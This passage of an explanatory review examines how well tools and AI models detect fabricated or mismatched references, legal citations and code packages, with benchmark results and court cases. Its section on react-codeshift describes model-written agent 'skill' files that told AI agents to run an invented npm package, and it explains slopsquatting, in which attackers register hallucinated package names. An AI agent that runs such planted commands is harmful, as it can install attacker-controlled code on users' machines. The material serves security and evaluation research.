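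They also built a checker of their own. One component extracts the reference from a PDF, and another looks for it in a store of previously verified references. If that fails, the system searches the web and then Google Scholar and publishers' pages, while a language model compares each field with the evidence. The following rates come from their counts:

| Checker | Altered set: false refs caught | Altered set: correct refs flagged | Real set: false refs caught | Real set: correct refs flagged |
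|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, but several checkers had inconsistent false positive rates. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the altered set, but 1,379 of 2,889 in the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower false positive rate on the real set than on the altered one. Anyone choosing between the two by their results on the altered set would have picked GPT-5.2, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower false positive rate on real manuscripts and caught nearly as many false references.

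The statistical test that the team offers in support covered only false references, which GPTZero caught at almost identical rates in the two sets. The test could not have revealed the problem with correct references, where GPTZero's false positive rate nearly tripled. References in real manuscripts have missing fields and odd formatting, which could explain some of the extra false alarms. Uneven use of search may explain others, since the team found that commercial chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

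Shi and colleagues' system does best on both sets, although they also designed the test. Its precision was 75% on the real set, where 14% of references were false. If only 2% were false, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 27%, close to that of bibtex-updater on *HALLMARK*.

Two features of the design could let composite errors through. The final judgment depends on whether each field is consistent with the retrieved evidence, which may come from several web pages, and the formula as written doesn't require one record to match every field. The system also accepts a new reference if its similarity score against a stored, verified reference exceeds 0.92, and a long reference with one wrong author might well score that high against the correct version. The team reports good overall detection, so such misses may be rare in practice, but an overall rate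 doesn't show how often composite errors get through.

### When a false reference gets its own record

A checker will accept a false reference if it finds a matching false record, and false references can create those records. Google Scholar, for example, lists some works only because other papers cite them. If one paper cites a work that does not exist, the resulting entry can lead a checker to accept the same reference in later papers.

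One of the NeurIPS references is to a nonexistent paper on depth estimation, "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari found the same false citation in the first version of a preprint on medical imaging, whose authors removed it in a later version. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the citation from the preprint and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand. Either way, correcting the preprint did not stop the false reference from appearing elsewhere.

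Polluted records make it harder to choose a rule for combining databases. If a checker flags a reference only when every database lacks it, real papers are protected from gaps in coverage, but a single polluted database can clear a false reference. If it flags a reference when any database lacks it, pollution is less of a problem, but the checker produces the many false alarms described above. A better approach is to weight records by their source. A record that a publisher registered with a DOI is stronger evidence than one that an index assembled from other papers' reference lists, because citing a false reference can add it to such an index but can't register a DOI for it.

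Shi and colleagues' system saves each reference it accepts and approves later references that match a saved copy. This is faster, but once the system accepts a false reference, it will keep accepting it until somebody removes the entry.

### Screening a whole conference

Conferences have begun to use these tools on submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker and, after confirming that a paper contained hallucinated references, rejected it without review. The organizers reported a significant false positive rate. Confirming each flag is essential because most flags at a conference are likely to be false alarms.

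The 2% prevalence used so far is probably too high for a conference. Kim and colleagues assume about 50 references per submission. If the 4,841 NeurIPS papers had that many, they would contain about 242,000 references, and the 100 false ones that GPTZero confirmed would make up 0.04%. At that prevalence, the cascade would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 9,000 correct references, so only about one flag in 90 would be right. At five minutes per flag, a person would need roughly 750 hours to check them all.

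GPTZero certainly missed some false references. If its checker caught 72% of them at NeurIPS, as it did in *CiteAudit*, the true number would be about 140, which barely changes the result. Even with 1,000 false references, ten times the confirmed number, nine in ten flags would still be false alarms. When Kim and colleagues tried to measure the prevalence of false references in real submissions, they could not distinguish it from zero.

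Computing costs are minor compared with the cost of having people review the flags. Checking half a million references, about the number in 10,000 submissions, would take bibtex-updater around 42 hours with eight copies running at once. Checking them with Opus 4.7 would cost about $2,500 at the prices that Kim and colleagues used.

Some false alarms would also come from steps before the check. When the team converted the ChatGPT citations into a standard format, a bug dropped the last author from some of them, and bibtex-updater then flagged correct citations as incomplete. Extracting references from thousands of PDFs creates many more chances for such mistakes, so an author accused of fabricating a reference needs to see which field failed and which record the checker used.

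Ansari proposes that conferences require automated verification at submission. Authors are better placed than conferences to run the check and resolve its flags. For a paper with 50 references, a false positive rate of 3.7% means about two false alarms. The author has presumably read the cited papers and can resolve both in a few minutes, while a conference would have to find someone to investigate thousands of flags on unfamiliar work.

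## Can a checker tell that a real court case does not support a claim?

Public concern about false legal citations began with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A database search would have shown that the cases did not exist.

Other false citations name real cases. American lawyers argue from earlier rulings, so a brief states a legal rule and cites a case in which a court adopted it. If the case is real but the court did not adopt that rule, only a support check will find the error.

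### The links in a legal citation

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tests AI models on citations such as *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier Medical Systems*, 134 F.3d 1458, 1464 (11th Cir. 1998). A court cited this case for the rule that judges should try to reconcile a jury's answers. An existence check confirms that a ruling begins at 134 F.3d 1458. Everything else has to match that ruling:

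| Part | In the example | What has to be true | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier Medical Systems* | The ruling at that location has this name | Consistency check |
| Court and year | 11th Cir. 1998 | This court issued the ruling in that year | Consistency check |
| Pinpoint page, or pincite | 1464 | The passage the writer relies on is on this page | Support check |
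| Quotation | "it is the duty of the courts to attempt to harmonize the answers" | The ruling contains these words | Support check |
| Proposition | Judges should try to reconcile a jury's answers | The ruling supports this claim | Support check |

The support checks need the text of the ruling, and the pinpoint check also needs its page numbers. A program can easily search the text for a quotation, but a correct quotation may not match exactly, because lawyers often shorten quotations or change words in brackets. The proposition is the hardest part to check, because a ruling can support a rule without stating it in the same words, and two passages about the same legal doctrine can support different conclusions.

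### How often ChatGPT gets citations wrong

In the ChatGPT experiment that produced the Grand Jury citation, Liu and colleagues found that the share of false citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. They wrote the 92 prompts by working backward from real court filings with AI errors. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use.

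These rates include only cases that don't exist and names that don't match the cited location. If a model cited a real case for a rule the court never adopted, the citation counted as correct, so the full error rates must be higher.

Newer models also make more work for whoever checks the citations, because they cite more cases per document and the cases are less famous. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o.

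### Five kinds of planted error

To find out whether AI could catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The team planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 each pair a real case with a language model's statement of its holding (what the court decided). The team checked these statements by hand and found only 42 correct.

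The table lists the five error types, with detection rates for three models that could search for and read rulings:

| Error | How the team made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Combined a made-up reporter with a random volume and page | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or location of another real case | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
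| Wrong pinpoint page | Changed it to an earlier page of the same ruling | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | Had a language model alter the holding, or used one of the false statements above | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

A nonexistent case is a pure invention. Wrong names, wrong pages and misrepresented content are composite errors, because the case is real but doesn't match the rest of the citation. Misquotations are harder to classify because the altered words probably appear in no ruling, so a search of every ruling could expose them without checking whether the quotation comes from the cited case.

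The team based the types on real filings. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania ruling, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a requirement about proving defamation that isn't in the ruling. Both are composite errors. A consistency check would catch the false *Tinch* citation, but catching the *Blackwell* error requires a support check.

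Each model had up to 30 steps per excerpt. It could look up citations on CourtListener (a free database of American rulings), search the web, and read the rulings it found. After every step, it updated a list of which items were correct, false, or still undecided.

With these tools, GPT-5 detected 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. Only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate and precision as twice their product divided by their sum, was 55.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. It detected fewer errors (62.8%), but its precision was 76.1% and its F1 score was higher, at 68.8%. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were false. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so both systems would have lower precision there.

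GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks. One planted citation, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", names a reporter that doesn't exist, so a program with a list of real reporters could reject it without looking up any case. An invented case with a real reporter's name and a plausible page number would be harder to catch.

The 83.2% for misrepresented content may also be too high for subtle errors. About 258 of the 416 examples in the full dataset are the false statements of holdings. The models that wrote these had only a case's citation and year, so many of the statements probably describe the wrong subject. That kind of error is easier to see than a lawyer's slight overstatement of a relevant ruling.

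### Rulings that checkers can't open

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pinpoint pages largely to closed databases. American court rulings are in the public domain, but their standard page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies often lack them. About a fifth of the rulings that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers for many of these rulings, but commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query.

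Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, but GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources, such as rulings that cite the same case, and left another 33 undecided. Canada has much less of this problem because its free national database, CanLII, has nearly every ruling since 2001.

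Better data would not have solved every problem, because GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The median excerpt has only two citations, but GPT-5 often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations.

Even so, the checker found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in use. One brief gave 216 F.3d 659 as the location of a case at 276 F.3d 659. Another cited page 67 of a Supreme Court ruling when the right page was 68.

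### Models that have the page and still miss the error

Verma removed the access problem by giving each model the text of the cited page, or the whole ruling if the citation had no pinpoint page. The model had to decide whether this text supported the claim. The citations came from two existing collections, one of court opinions and one of legal briefs. Verma kept only those that directly support a legal claim, about 70% of the total, and then altered them at three levels of difficulty:

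- **Easy:** the citation points to a case from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** it points to another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this change.
- **Hard:** it points to the right case but the wrong page.

Verma tested 13 models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 14 configurations. Across all 14, they caught 93–100% of the easy errors and, in court opinions, 74–93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The table shows six of the configurations:

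| Model | Opinions: unrelated case caught | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: correct citations flagged | Briefs: wrong page caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 61% | 35% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 56% | 12% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49% | 16% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 100% | 60% | 13% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 37% | 4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 56% | 11% | 83% |

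GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also flagged about a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms and caught the fewest wrong pages. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse than GPT-5. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught more errors without raising more false alarms, but it still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions. Today's leading models are newer and may do better.

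Verma suggests, but did not test, that models did better on briefs because briefs make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more. The result for briefs is also less certain because that collection has only 145 citations with pinpoint pages.

GPT-5 caught 53% of the wrong pages in LePhantomCite, where it had to find the ruling on its own, and 56% in Verma's opinions, where it was given the page. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but free access to every page would probably not solve the problem.

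### Mistaking the right subject for support

Verma changed the pinpoint page in the *Technical Resource Services* citation from 1464 to 1467. Page 1467 discusses a company's business reasons in an antitrust dispute and does not address reconciling a jury's answers. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, explaining that the text "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view of the answers.

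For roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave an explanation like this one, citing support that is not on the page. When the missed error involved a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A plain text search would have flagged those cases.

Verma concludes that the models accept a page because it covers the right subject, without checking whether it supports the specific claim. Another page of the same ruling usually concerns the same dispute and often the same law, unlike a page from an unrelated case. This would explain why detection falls so sharply from the easy errors to the hard ones. The models' explanations are weaker evidence, because a model's stated reason for a verdict may not be what produced it.

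Verma then tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to confirm that any quoted words were on the page, to judge support for the specific claim, and not to write "expressly states" unless the page contained those words or a close paraphrase. It also gave an example of a wrong page from the right case, which was the *Technical Resource Services* citation itself. On court opinions, this page-grounded prompt had the following effect:

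| Model | Wrong pages caught, before → after | Correct citations flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% |

Every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on citations with a quotation and by 10.5 points on those without one, so the gains did not come only from matching quotations.

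However, every model also flagged more correct citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical in general rather than more selective, which is right for most of them. On court opinions, the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, which determines precision at a given prevalence, rose only for Claude Opus 4.6, from 8.9 to 10.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 5.0 to 2.1, so each flag became weaker evidence of a wrong page. These ratios are approximate because the false positive rates also include citations without a pinpoint page.

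### Wrong pages as a stand-in for real errors

A changed page number is only a proxy for the errors that worry courts. In Verma's hard examples, the case does support the claim, usually a few pages away, so a judge who noticed the mismatch could find the right passage. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, no page of the cited ruling supported the claim. The two errors look alike to a checker that sees only one page, because in both cases the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. But Verma's examples don't measure how well a checker would do if it had to search a whole ruling before concluding that the support isn't there.

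Some altered citations may also still be correct, because a ruling can make the same point on several pages. Three legal analysts labeled samples of the citations without seeing the intended answers, and on average agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A perfect checker might therefore score below 100%. Some apparent false alarms may be justified too, since lawyers and judges make mistakes in the original citations.

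Verma first tried having a language model write subtle misstatements, which would have been closer to the real problem. This failed because the model often changed text that belonged to other citations. Liu and colleagues used a similar method for their misrepresented holdings, and a second expert agreed with 95% of a sample of 40.

In a smaller test, Verma replaced a cited case with one that the original case criticizes or distinguishes (explains why it does not apply). With the standard prompt, the models caught between 68% and 100% of these errors, though each set had fewer than 40 examples. These results don't support Verma's suggestion that such errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

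### False citations in court

Liu and colleagues combined their own search with public datasets and found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which had 100 entries on October 28, up from two or three known cases in February 2025 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). About 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. The list includes suspected and disputed cases. The Guardian counted a 101st case in early November, according to an excerpt in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

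Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

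Like the counts of false references, these counts probably underrepresent composite errors, which readers can easily miss. In a case involving a motion to dismiss, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances in which a cited ruling did not support the claim, came from the wrong jurisdiction or was misquoted. The opposing side had pointed out only one problem, a quotation that was not in the cited ruling.

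In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer's corrections to a brief made its errors harder to find. The plaintiffs filed the brief in January, and five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The corrected version removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

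The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, nearly always share the financial interests of the organizations they serve. The lawyer had told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real ruling about using company money for personal benefit, but Will found that the principle does not appear in it, so the citation is a composite error. A text search can expose a false quotation, but once the quotation marks are removed, a checker has to read the ruling and judge what it supports.

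Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will did not hold the firm responsible, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and it had trained more than 200 employees.

The judge had seen this kind of error before. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) found that some of the authorities in a motion "do not stand for the cited propositions".

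In the 101st British case, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had to decide whether to continue prosecuting a child. Her written decision referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist. The Guardian understands that the fake case came from an AI response during an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

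When the child's lawyers disputed the citation, the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real case from 2009. The lawyers replied that the legal principles in her decision were not in that case either (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). If they were right, she had replaced a fictitious case with a composite error. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but it did not settle whether *R v JTB* supported the principles. The judges instead considered whether the principles were wrong in law, rejected the criticisms of them, and dismissed the challenge.

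## What do import, type and registry checks miss in generated code?

Code is easier to check than a citation because a computer can run it, but many tools check generated code before anyone runs it. Most of these tools look for names that don't exist, so they can miss errors in a program that uses only real names but still crashes or gives the wrong answer.

Programmers build on code that other people have written. In Python, the language in most of the studies below, a module is a file of ready-made code that a program loads with an `import` statement. Some modules come with Python in its standard library. Others come in packages, bundles of code that programmers download and install. A registry stores packages under unique names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Python's registry, PyPI, had about 857,000 names and JavaScript's, npm, had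 about 4.2 million. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

A package's name often differs from the name a program imports. A programmer installs scikit-learn but writes `import sklearn`, and installs Pillow but writes `import PIL`. A checker that confuses the two names will flag correct code.

### Two errors made from real names

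The line `from sklearn.metrics import train_test_split` is meant to load a function from scikit-learn, a machine-learning package. The module `sklearn.metrics` exists and contains functions for scoring predictions. The function `train_test_split` also exists, and divides data into one part for training a model and another for testing it. But the function is in a different module, `sklearn.model_selection`, so the line is a composite error in which the pairing of module and function is wrong.

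Import resolution catches this error. Python loads `sklearn.metrics`, doesn't find `train_test_split` in it, and raises an `ImportError`. Like looking up a DOI, this joint check needs only one lookup, because the module's name leads to everything the module contains.

The second example uses NumPy, a numerical package usually imported as `np`. Suppose a user has the measurements 1, 2 and 3, a sample from a larger group, and asks for their standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The average is 2, so the differences from it are −1, 0 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. The sample formula divides this sum by one less than the number of measurements and takes the square root, which gives √(2/2) = 1.0. The formula for a complete population divides by the number of measurements instead, which gives √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

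NumPy's `np.std` uses the population formula unless the programmer sets `ddof=1`. If a user asks for the sample standard deviation and a model writes `np.std([1, 2, 3])`, every name is real and in the right place, and the program runs without a warning, but it returns the population value, 0.816.

| Check | `train_test_split` from `sklearn.metrics` | `np.std` for a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Do the module and function exist? | Pass | Pass |
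| Does the module contain the function? | Fail | Pass |
| Does the function accept this kind of input? | Python stops before this point | Pass |
| Does the program run? | Fail | Pass |
| Is the result for [1, 2, 3] equal to 1.0? | Not applicable | Fail |

Only a test of the result catches the second error. The same line is correct for a user who wants the population formula, so no tool could find the error by reading the code alone.

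### How much static analysis catches

A static analyzer examines code without running it. It can resolve imports and check types, which are kinds of values such as numbers, text and lists. For example, it can warn that a program passes text to a function that accepts only numbers.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how many library errors static analysis tools find. (A library is a package or module that offers ready-made functions.) They collected Python code from six models: Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The tasks came from three benchmarks, DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench, which require libraries and include tests. The team counted an error as a library hallucination if the code used a module, function or argument that didn't exist but would have worked if it had.

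Several of their examples are composite errors. One program passes the setting `suffixes` to the function that creates a table in pandas, a data-analysis package. The setting is real, but it belongs to the function that merges tables. Another program imports `joblib` from `sklearn.externals`, which works only if the user has an older version of scikit-learn installed.

The better of the two analyzers, Pyright, detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations:

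| Benchmark | Code from Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Code from the three small models |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 75–85% | 39–52% |
| ODEX | 26–71% | 30–36% |
| BigCodeBench | 14–24% | 27–44% |

The other analyzer, Mypy, caught between 3% and 70%. The team also asked OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, whether each program would run, and it caught between 2% and 78%. Pyright also raised many false alarms. On BigCodeBench, only 28–34% of the programs it flagged from the three larger models contained an error.

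These detection rates count any flag on a faulty program, even if the flag concerns something else. To see how often the tools found the real problem, the team examined 200 library hallucinations from each benchmark by hand. They also judged whether any static method could have caught each one.

| Share of the sampled errors | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy or Pyright flagged the program | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
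| The flag identified the real problem | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| A static method could in principle catch the error | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, only about one flag in five pointed to the real problem, so a programmer who trusted the others would have looked in the wrong place.

The last row shows the estimated ceiling for static analysis, between 48.5% and 77%. Better tools could get closer to that ceiling, mainly by tracking how data change as a program runs. For instance, averaging one column of a table in pandas can produce a different type of object from averaging two, and current analyzers often fail to infer which type results. The ceilings are based on human judgment and on errors from older models, so they may differ for newer models.

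### Errors that no static method could catch

Miranda-Pena and colleagues found three causes of error that no static method can address.

Some errors depend on the data. A program might filter a table and then use the rows that remain. An analyzer can determine that the result is a table, but not whether any rows are left.

Some errors come from unclear requests. In BigCodeBench, several prompts mention a "dataset" without saying what form it takes. The model writes code that would be correct for a pandas table, but the test supplies a NumPy array and the program crashes. Unclear requests caused 37% of the sampled errors on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench, compared with 1% on DS-1000, where the prompts are longer.

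Other failures come from the tests themselves. Between 2.8% and 6.5% of the sampled errors occurred because the benchmark's own test code was faulty.

The ceilings would be lower if they covered errors like the one with `np.std`. The team sampled only programs that failed because of an imagined library feature, and `np.std` is a real function that runs normally.

### Invented packages

A package hallucination occurs when a model recommends a package that doesn't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models recommended, 19.7% were not in the registries. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

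An invented package name normally causes a harmless error, because the registry has nothing to install. It becomes dangerous if someone publishes malicious code under that name. Attackers can predict which names to use because models tend to repeat the names they invent. When Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns.

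This attack is called slopsquatting, after "AI slop" and typosquatting, an older attack that uses misspelled package names. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025, though researchers had described the attack earlier. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the attack by publishing a harmless package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. Willison (2024) reports that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months.

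### How react-codeshift spread

A language model combined the names of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift", a package that did not exist. Both real packages help programmers rewrite large amounts of code automatically. Facebook's jscodeshift is a general tool, and react-codemod contains rewriting rules for React, a popular JavaScript library. The invented name spread to hundreds of software projects before anyone registered it.

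Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name react-codeshift to one change to a public GitHub project on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 model-written "skills", instruction files for AI agents. At least two told the agent to run react-codeshift with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs an npm package. The instructions looked convincing because they included file paths modeled on those of real rewriting tools.

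Other people then copied the files. By January 2026, the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories (project folders), most of them direct copies of the original. One user had put it in more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese. None of the repositories belonged to a major project.

Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on January 14, 2026, with an empty package. An unused package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated copying and security scans, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to AI agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but the published figures cover less than a week, and download counts don't show who ran the command.

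### How many invented names merge real ones?

Nobody seems to have measured how often invented names combine two real ones, as react-codeshift does. Aikido, the security company that published Eriksen's account, says that Spracklen and colleagues found that 38% of invented names were "conflations" of this kind. They did not measure this. They counted how many single-character changes separate each invented Python name from the closest real one:

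| Changes needed to reach a real name | Share of invented Python names |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Aikido's 38% appears to be the middle row under a different label. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) correctly describes the same figure as moderate similarity to real packages.

The number of changes doesn't reliably show whether a name is a merger. react-codeshift is five changes from react-codemod, which would put it in the middle row, but Aikido's example, express-mongoose, is eight changes from mongoose and nine from express. A name in the middle row may also resemble a single real package without combining two.

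Spracklen and colleagues measured a related error. They found that 8.7% of the invented Python package names were real JavaScript packages in npm, which the model had recommended for the wrong language. A checker that searched both the Python and JavaScript registries without considering the language would accept these names.

### Have newer models stopped inventing packages?

Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They produced 199,840 responses to the same prompts. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, reports that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate had barely changed. The gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model tested.

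All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the test. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character.

Models invent packages much less often in some kinds of work than in others. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) tested six models on 189 BigCodeBench tasks, which mostly use well-known libraries, and found a rate near zero. Churilov's prompts covered a wider range, and the rate was higher for prompts based on package descriptions (about 5%) than for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow (2–3%). A single rate for AI-generated code therefore means little unless readers know which prompts were used.

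### When registration makes an existence check misleading

Before January 14, an existence check would have rejected react-codeshift. After Eriksen registered the name, the same check would have accepted it, although the instructions had not changed. Registering an invented name turns it into a composite error, because the name is now real but the package is not the tool that the instructions describe. Spracklen and colleagues call this "the illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter article on their study. A false reference can similarly gain an entry in a scholarly index, but a package entry is worse because whoever creates it controls the code that users download.

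In Churilov's data, someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Researchers and companies also register such names to keep attackers away, so the 25 registrations can't all be counted as attacks.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. During that time, people registered one of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1% of each group. The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%.

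The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had already published malware. The registries had removed the malicious code, but npm keeps a placeholder under 13 of the names, so an existence check would still accept those 13.

To avoid being misled by later registrations, Churilov compared the date each package first appeared with the date the model produced its name. If the package came later, the model had invented the name. A developer can similarly check whether a package is newer than the model's training data. If it is, the model can't have learned about it in training, and unless the model looked the package up, either the match is a coincidence or someone registered the name to trap users.

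### Suspicious packages that already exist

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, studied smaller models that run on personal computers. Their checker first looks for a package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a second program checks whether its name and registry entry look suspicious. In 385 runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, the checker flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have accepted them. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

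That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The second program relies mostly on how many people maintain a package and whether its entry links to GitHub, and neither shows that the package is malicious. Many flags may have been false alarms. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 36 were for `pil`, and correct code loads Pillow with `import PIL`. Another 18 were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also the import names of well-known projects. So 60% of these flags fell on names that are correct in an `import` statement. The same names can be wrong in a `pip install` command, because PyPI may have a different package under that name.

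The checker has a list that maps import names such as `PIL` to the right packages, but it uses the list only when PyPI has no package with the imported name. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security, because if the list came first, an attacker could register one of the import names and the checker would approve it. But this order also means the checker evaluates an unrelated package called `pil` when the code needs Pillow.

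Hillah and colleagues treat registry details more cautiously. Their checker gives each flag a probability, and a recently registered package with no listed author gets only about 30%. On 100 prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries, this method flagged ten programs that the existence check had passed. All ten used one of two real packages, and the team considers neither proven malicious. A careful attacker could avoid such a check because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, attackers can write convincing documentation and create a GitHub page for a fake package.

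### Correct names that checkers counted as false

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates and a longer list of shared names. Of the names dropped from that list in the November revision, 26 were correct imports whose packages have different names. Packages missing from the old registry lists caused other false alarms. Fixing these errors and making smaller corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

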